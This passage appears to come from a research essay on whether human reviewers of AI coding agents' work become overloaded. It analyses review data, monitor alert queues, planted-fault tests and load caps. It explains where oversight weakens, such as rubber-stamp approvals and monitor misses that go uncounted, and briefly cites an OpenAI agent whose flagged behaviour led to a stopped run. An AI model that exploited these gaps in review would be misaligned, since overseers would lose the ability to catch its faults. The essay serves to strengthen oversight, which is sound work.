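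These results may mean that the company adapted successfully. Much of the old human review may have added little, and reviewers may have learned which changes needed a close look while AI reviewers covered the routine ones. Merge and revert rates stayed stable while the load doubled, which is what a plateau looks like. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were also no less likely than the others to get a human review. After the mandate they drew about 9 per cent more human comments, so reviewers weren't scrutinising AI work less than other work.

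The other reading is a latent decrement, in which the company maintained its output by giving up checks whose value would show only later. Merge rates can't detect this, because reviewers decide what merges, and a reviewer who looks less closely will approve more. Reverts can miss it too, because they happen only after someone has found the fault. He and colleagues note that their measures cover short periods and leave out outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. They take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't rule out some loss of quality.

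Such harm could easily go unnoticed in these numbers. Suppose one pull request in 50 contains a fault that only a reader careful enough to leave a comment would catch. Early in 2025, 61 out of every 100 pull requests had no human comment, so 1.2 per cent of all pull requests would merge with such a fault. In April 2026, 79 out of 100 had none, so the share would rise to 1.6 per cent. With three times as many pull requests, the company would merge about four times as many hidden faults. If developers found and reverted only a tenth of them within a few weeks, the revert rate would rise by 0.04 percentage points, too little to notice. To decide between the interpretations, the company could have an expert closely read a random sample of the changes approved without comment and count the faults.

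Trust complicates both readings. Reviewers may have commented less because they had too little time, or because the AI-written code had usually been fine and they had come to trust it, as the student pilots did with their warning aid. He and colleagues had no ratings of strain that might distinguish these explanations. In activity records, developers worked about 15 days a month after the change, up from 14, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. These figures overstate any extra work, since every additional pull request leaves a timestamp, and they cover developers in general rather than reviewers specifically.

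The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects. Its developers chose when to start using AI, so the doubling can't all be credited to the tools. He and colleagues' main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase for the same developer. The cause matters less here, because reviewers faced the doubled load either way.

### Review in open-source projects

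*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests in public software projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and counts how many received a formal review from a person other than the author. By the end of the period, 17 per cent showed traces of AI use, and the true share is probably higher. Pull requests without such traces got a human review about 80 per cent of the time, about the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 points lower for those with traces, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

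The paper's "fleet operators", presumably contributors who run many agents, had a much lower rate. People reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of their pull requests. But these contributors' rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, when the researchers could detect no AI-written pull requests. The gap is now more than 50 points, and about 30 points of it already existed then. Only the remaining 20 or so could be an effect of the extra load that agents put on reviewers, and contributors' habits or the kind of projects they work on could explain part of that too.

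*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports a similar lack of scrutiny in open-source work that people and AI wrote together. Most of these pull requests closed without explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing, and reviewers approved work from these outsiders faster and with less scrutiny than work from core members. When people wrote the code without AI, pull requests from outsiders took longer to merge. The lighter scrutiny of outsiders' work with AI suggests that something other than load, such as trust in the AI or a run of small, simple changes, decided where reviewers looked, since reviewers near their limit might be expected to save their attention for changes from people who know the code least.

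## Whether overload in overseeing AI agents would show in time

Nobody has published an experiment that gives reviewers of AI agents' work more and more to check until they fail, as NASA did with air traffic controllers, so how their performance would decline is unknown. It is easier to work out how much of the decline a supervisor would notice, because that depends largely on how an organisation arranges the work.

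### Comparing the two jobs

An aircraft can't wait for long before it runs short of fuel, as at Barcelona. Finished software can usually wait a week without becoming harder to check, unless colleagues have changed the code around it. The wait instead reduces the agents' output. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Anthropic found that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person. A manager who sees that figure has a strong reason to shorten the wait.

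A controller who overlooks a conflict often finds out within minutes, because radar shows the two aircraft coming too close. Some lapses leave no trace, but the most serious ones do. A reviewer who approves a faulty item may find out a month later, when something breaks, or never. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on checking AI output in fields where errors are costly, points out that institutions observe and respond to only the errors their reviewers catch. Missed errors increase with volume but do not appear in the institutions' own records.

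Flow managers, supervisors and the controller herself can all limit a controller's load. A reviewer's load depends on whoever starts the agents, who may have an output target to meet. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set the output target, and the load on each reviewer doubled. A reviewer can limit her own workload by reading less carefully, which nobody has to authorise.

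A controller's colleagues can hear her talking too fast or notice that she has gone quiet. A reviewer reads in silence, and her approval looks the same whether she spent ten seconds or ten minutes on it. She may not notice the difference either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) appears to describe the same experiment with 36 overseers of a coding agent, and it reports that people's confidence stayed flat across tasks although the share of defects they found varied substantially. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that made people faster and more confident but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A reviewer's feeling that all is well is therefore even less reliable than a controller's.

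Supervising a reviewer is easier in one way, because her software can record when she opened each item, how long she kept it open and what she decided, whereas much of what colleagues notice about a controller is never logged.

### Agents that wait and agents that carry on

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on using AI to write, protect and test software, Ghanem (2026) distinguishes two arrangements that people often group together as human oversight. In one, a person approves each action before the agent takes it. In the other, an accountable person sets limits in advance, the agent acts freely within them, and a supervisor can stop it and checks a sample of its actions afterwards.

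When agents wait for approval, overload can appear as delay. Suppose a reviewer needs 12 minutes to check an item properly and works 480 minutes a day, so she can check 40. If 44 arrive each day, the queue grows by four a day and after ten working days holds 40 items, a full day's work. If 80 arrive, she is a day behind by the first evening. For a supervisor this is about the best warning available, because the backlog is visible while every approved item has still had a proper check.

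The queue is a warning of overload only while the reviewer spends 12 minutes on each item. If she cuts that to six minutes, she clears 80 items a day and the queue disappears, but she misses more faults. An organisation can remove the warning in the same way. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from first human review to merging, after allowing for author, month and size. The company later shortened such delays by sending many pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

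When agents carry on unless someone stops them, no work piles up, because they finish at their own pace whether or not anyone is looking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an agent keeps acting while a person considers an objection, the rejection may come after other things already depend on the result. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that, so nearly all the delay came after the review had begun.

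Alerts from such monitors can form a queue. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 alerts at a company where people review about 50 a week, the number Anthropic has reported for ordinary weeks. Clearing them at that rate would take 100 weeks, though staff could presumably review far more in an emergency. The queue can give a supervisor a measure of delay even when agents don't wait for review, but it covers only behaviour that the monitor flagged. If the monitor passes a harmful action and nobody samples it, the miss goes uncounted.

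Ghanem still prefers the freer arrangement for actions that someone can quickly undo. He argues that a person who must approve many actions becomes complacent and catches fewer errors than one who audits a sample. This is plausible, but someone has to notice that an action was wrong before it can be undone, so the sample has to be large enough to find the errors.

### A reviewer with 480 minutes

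In the next example, a reviewer shortens her checks as work increases. She has 480 minutes a day, 5 per cent of the items are faulty, and she approves every item in which she finds no fault. The detection rates are assumed because no study has measured them for people who review agents' work.

| Items a day | Minutes per item | Detection (assumed) | Faulty items | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
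| 40 | 12 | 80% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 80 | 6 | 60% | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 160 | 3 | 25% | 8 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

Her output doubles twice, and she still finishes each day with an empty queue. The number of faults she catches each day goes from 1.6 to 2.4 to 2.0, so a manager who counts them would think she was doing at least as well as before. But the number that escape rises 15-fold, to 6 a day. If she had kept detecting 80 per cent, 1.6 a day would still have escaped at the highest load because there were more items. The other 4.4 escape because her checks are shorter.

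The size of the loss depends on how quickly detection falls as she has less time. If detection halved each time her minutes halved, from 80 per cent to 40 to 20, she would catch 1.6 faults a day at every load, and every additional fault would escape. If she could find nearly as much in three minutes as in 12, the company would lose very little by quadrupling her work. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This is some evidence that detection falls when people have less time, but it doesn't establish the particular rates assumed here.

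### What a supervisor could measure

The simplest measure is the age of the oldest item waiting. Pistillo and colleagues propose a fuller version that adds the time from an agent's action to the alert, from the alert to human review, and from review to a remedy. They suggest that governments treat a sudden increase as a sign that reviewers are under stress. In the example above, however, the reviewer clears everything on the day it arrives, so the queue looks just as healthy at all three loads.

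A supervisor could see the change at once in minutes per item, which would fall from 12 to 6 at the first doubling, when the number of escaped faults is still fairly small. This measure is equivalent to a controller's average time per aircraft. Ghanem suggests comparing the typical review time with the time available for the decision, which should be longer than a competent reviewer needs. A supervisor also has to allow for size. In the period after the target, the typical AI-written pull request at He and colleagues' company had 66 changed lines, against 41 for the others, so a reviewer who spent the same time on both would have read the AI-written one faster. Logs also count an item left open over lunch as a long review. And a fall in minutes can be harmless if practice or a better display has made checking quicker.

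The share of items sent back falls from 4 per cent to 3 and then to 1.25 as load rises. Regulators have suggested watching this share. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they assessed its output. Over ten working days, our reviewer would send back 16 items out of 400 at the lowest load and 24 out of 800 at the middle one, and chance could easily produce that difference in shares. Only the drop to 20 out of 1,600 at the highest load would stand out.

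Even a clear drop in the share sent back is ambiguous, because better agents also give reviewers less to send back. If the agents' fault rate fell from 5 per cent to about 1.6 and the reviewer still caught 80 per cent of faults, she would send back the same two items a day out of 160. Ghanem proposes comparing the share sent back with the machine's measured error rate, because someone who never rejects the work of a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it.

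A second person could measure the error rate by thoroughly reading a random sample of approved items, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends for estimating what a monitor has missed. This is slow. At 160 items a day, about one approved item in 26 is faulty, so a second reader who takes 12 minutes over each item and catches 80 per cent of faults would find one every six and a half hours. At 40 items a day, the second reader would need about three working days to find one.

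### Planting known faults

A supervisor can learn much more from each check by planting faults whose location she knows. Airports have long done this with baggage screeners. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that real threats are so rare that screeners become less likely to report them and almost never learn whether they would have noticed one. The planted images make threats more common, give screeners regular feedback and give the airport a detection rate, which was 88 per cent at the European airport in the study. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum, and those screeners must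 pass a test before they resume work.

The idea of checking people's work with planted test items is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspection. For AI, the ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's guidance on auditing AI, lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report the share of planted flaws that both automated monitors and human reviewers miss. Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers.

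A combined score for the monitor and the human reviewer can hide a decline in the reviewer's performance. Suppose the monitor catches 90 per cent of planted faults and the reviewer sees the rest. If she catches 80 per cent of those, the two together catch 98 per cent. If she catches only 25 per cent, they still catch 92.5 per cent. To measure her performance separately, a supervisor has to put some planted faults directly in her queue, bypassing the monitor.

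Suppose our reviewer gets one planted fault a day for ten working days, and the supervisor investigates if the reviewer catches five or fewer. If the faults are equally hard and the reviewer detects 80 per cent, chance alone would trigger an investigation 3 per cent of the time. If her detection rate has fallen to 25 per cent, she would trigger one 98 per cent of the time. The test is poor at spotting the intermediate stage, as a reviewer who detects 60 per cent would trigger an investigation only 37 per cent of the time. With 40 planted faults and an investigation at 27 or fewer catches, the false alarm rate would be about 4 per cent, and the test would flag the reviewer who detects 60 per cent 87 per cent of the time.

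The larger test takes eight weeks at one planted fault a day. Even the shorter one takes two weeks, during which 60 real faults would escape at the highest load. A team of four could collect 40 results in two weeks by pooling their scores, but the average might hide one person in trouble. If three reviewers score 80 per cent and one scores 25, the team still averages 66. Planted faults therefore work best when the supervisor also tracks minutes per item, which changes immediately. The supervisor can then test a reviewer more often if that person's minutes per item drop sharply.

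### Recognition, gaming and added load

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted faults. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, and after correcting for how they had chosen the images, 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for those projected onto bags. Such flaws could also do harm if screeners start looking for badly inserted images instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, because screeners saw two-thirds of the images as realistic.

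A good score on planted faults is less reassuring if the reviewer can recognise them by their style, but if she still misses half of them, she is probably missing at least half of the real ones too. A fall in her score over time is also informative, provided the planted faults stay equally recognisable. An organisation could make them more realistic by reusing faults that its own agents produced and that somebody found later. This would also help with another problem, which is that a reviewer who has read an agent's explanation may adopt its assumptions and overlook the errors the agent tends to make. Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on the AI's own faults by the miss rate on faults from elsewhere. If a reviewer misses 50 per cent of the AI's faults and 20 per cent of the others, the ratio is 2.5, and a test that used only faults from elsewhere would make her look much better at catching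 the AI's faults than she is.

Reviewers can also game the measures. A reviewer can leave items open to lengthen her recorded time, or reject a few harmless ones to raise the share she sends back. She can even score 100 per cent on planted faults by rejecting everything, so the supervisor also has to count the good items she sends back. Gaming becomes more likely when pay or a job depends on the scores. Reviewers would have less reason to cheat if the supervisor used the scores only to adjust their load. Adjusting the load would also suit the problem better than the airports' response of retraining, which helps people who lack skill. The supervisor could cut a reviewer's load for two weeks and repeat the test. If her score recovers, the load was probably the cause.

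Finally, planted faults add work. Checking one properly each day takes 12 of the reviewer's 480 minutes, or 2.5 per cent. Somebody also has to write the faults and, more importantly, remove them. Unlike an imaginary bomb that a screener misses, which never reaches an aircraft, a planted security hole would enter the product if the reviewer approved it and nothing intercepted it. When agents wait for approval, software can withdraw the item as soon as she decides. If they carry on unless stopped, another agent could build on the fault within minutes, so the test would need a separate copy of the system.

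### Limits on the load

A supervisor can cap the load in advance instead of depending on these signs. *Flow-by-Flow* states the basic condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the time each needs and C is the time reviewers have. With 480 minutes and 12 minutes an item, our reviewer can properly check at most 40 items. A cap of 40 leaves no time for a difficult item or a spell of slow work. If the organisation borrowed the 70 per cent threshold from research on missile operators, the cap would be 28 items, leaving 144 minutes spare. A cap set in minutes would be better still, because items, like aircraft, vary in how long they take to handle.

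Airport security also has a precedent for a fixed limit. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes during a session, and many airports would find longer sessions practical. Such a limit is somewhat arbitrary, but a supervisor can enforce it without judging how anyone is coping.

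An organisation with a cap has to decide what happens to the excess. *Oversight Has a Capacity (2026)*, a study of software that decides which of an agent's actions need a person's approval, found that safety was highest when the software sent people only some of the actions, because reviewers tire and start to approve without looking. Our example shows a similar pattern. When 160 items arrive, the reviewer catches 2.0 faults if she gives every item three minutes, 2.4 if she gives a random half of them six minutes, and 1.6 if she gives a random quarter 12 minutes. If software could sort the items so that the 40 most suspicious contained 60 per cent of the faults, she would catch 3.8 by giving each of those 12 minutes. That is the best result for one person here, and 4.2 faults a day would still get through. With four reviewers checking 40 items each, 1.6 would get through.

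Neither the reviewer nor a manager whose target depends on output should have the authority to raise the cap. The reviewer may feel fine while already missing faults. The manager sees good results, idle agents and, at a 70 per cent cap, a reviewer with more than two hours to spare each day. Ghanem leaves any expansion of what agents may do without approval to an accountable owner who is independent of the team that builds or runs the models and whose name goes on the record. The same rule would suit a load cap. In the Washington tower, by contrast, supervisors could combine positions at their discretion and no longer had to log why.

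A sensible owner would raise the cap in small steps, test reviewers with planted faults at each step, and let any emergency increase expire automatically. Lowering the cap should be easier than raising it, so a reviewer can ask for less work without proving she is failing. The cap should also limit the agents directly. For example, software could stop new agents from starting when the unreviewed work exceeds what the reviewers can check in a day. Otherwise the excess would build up, and someone would be under pressure to approve it unread.

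This works only where one organisation controls all the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes that situation from shared platforms, where several organisations agree on rules, and from the open internet, where no one is in charge. A public software project is close to the open-internet case, because strangers can send it as many agent-written changes as they like. Its maintainers can cap how many they review but can't make the agents stop, so they need to treat an unread change as rejected until someone has time to read it.
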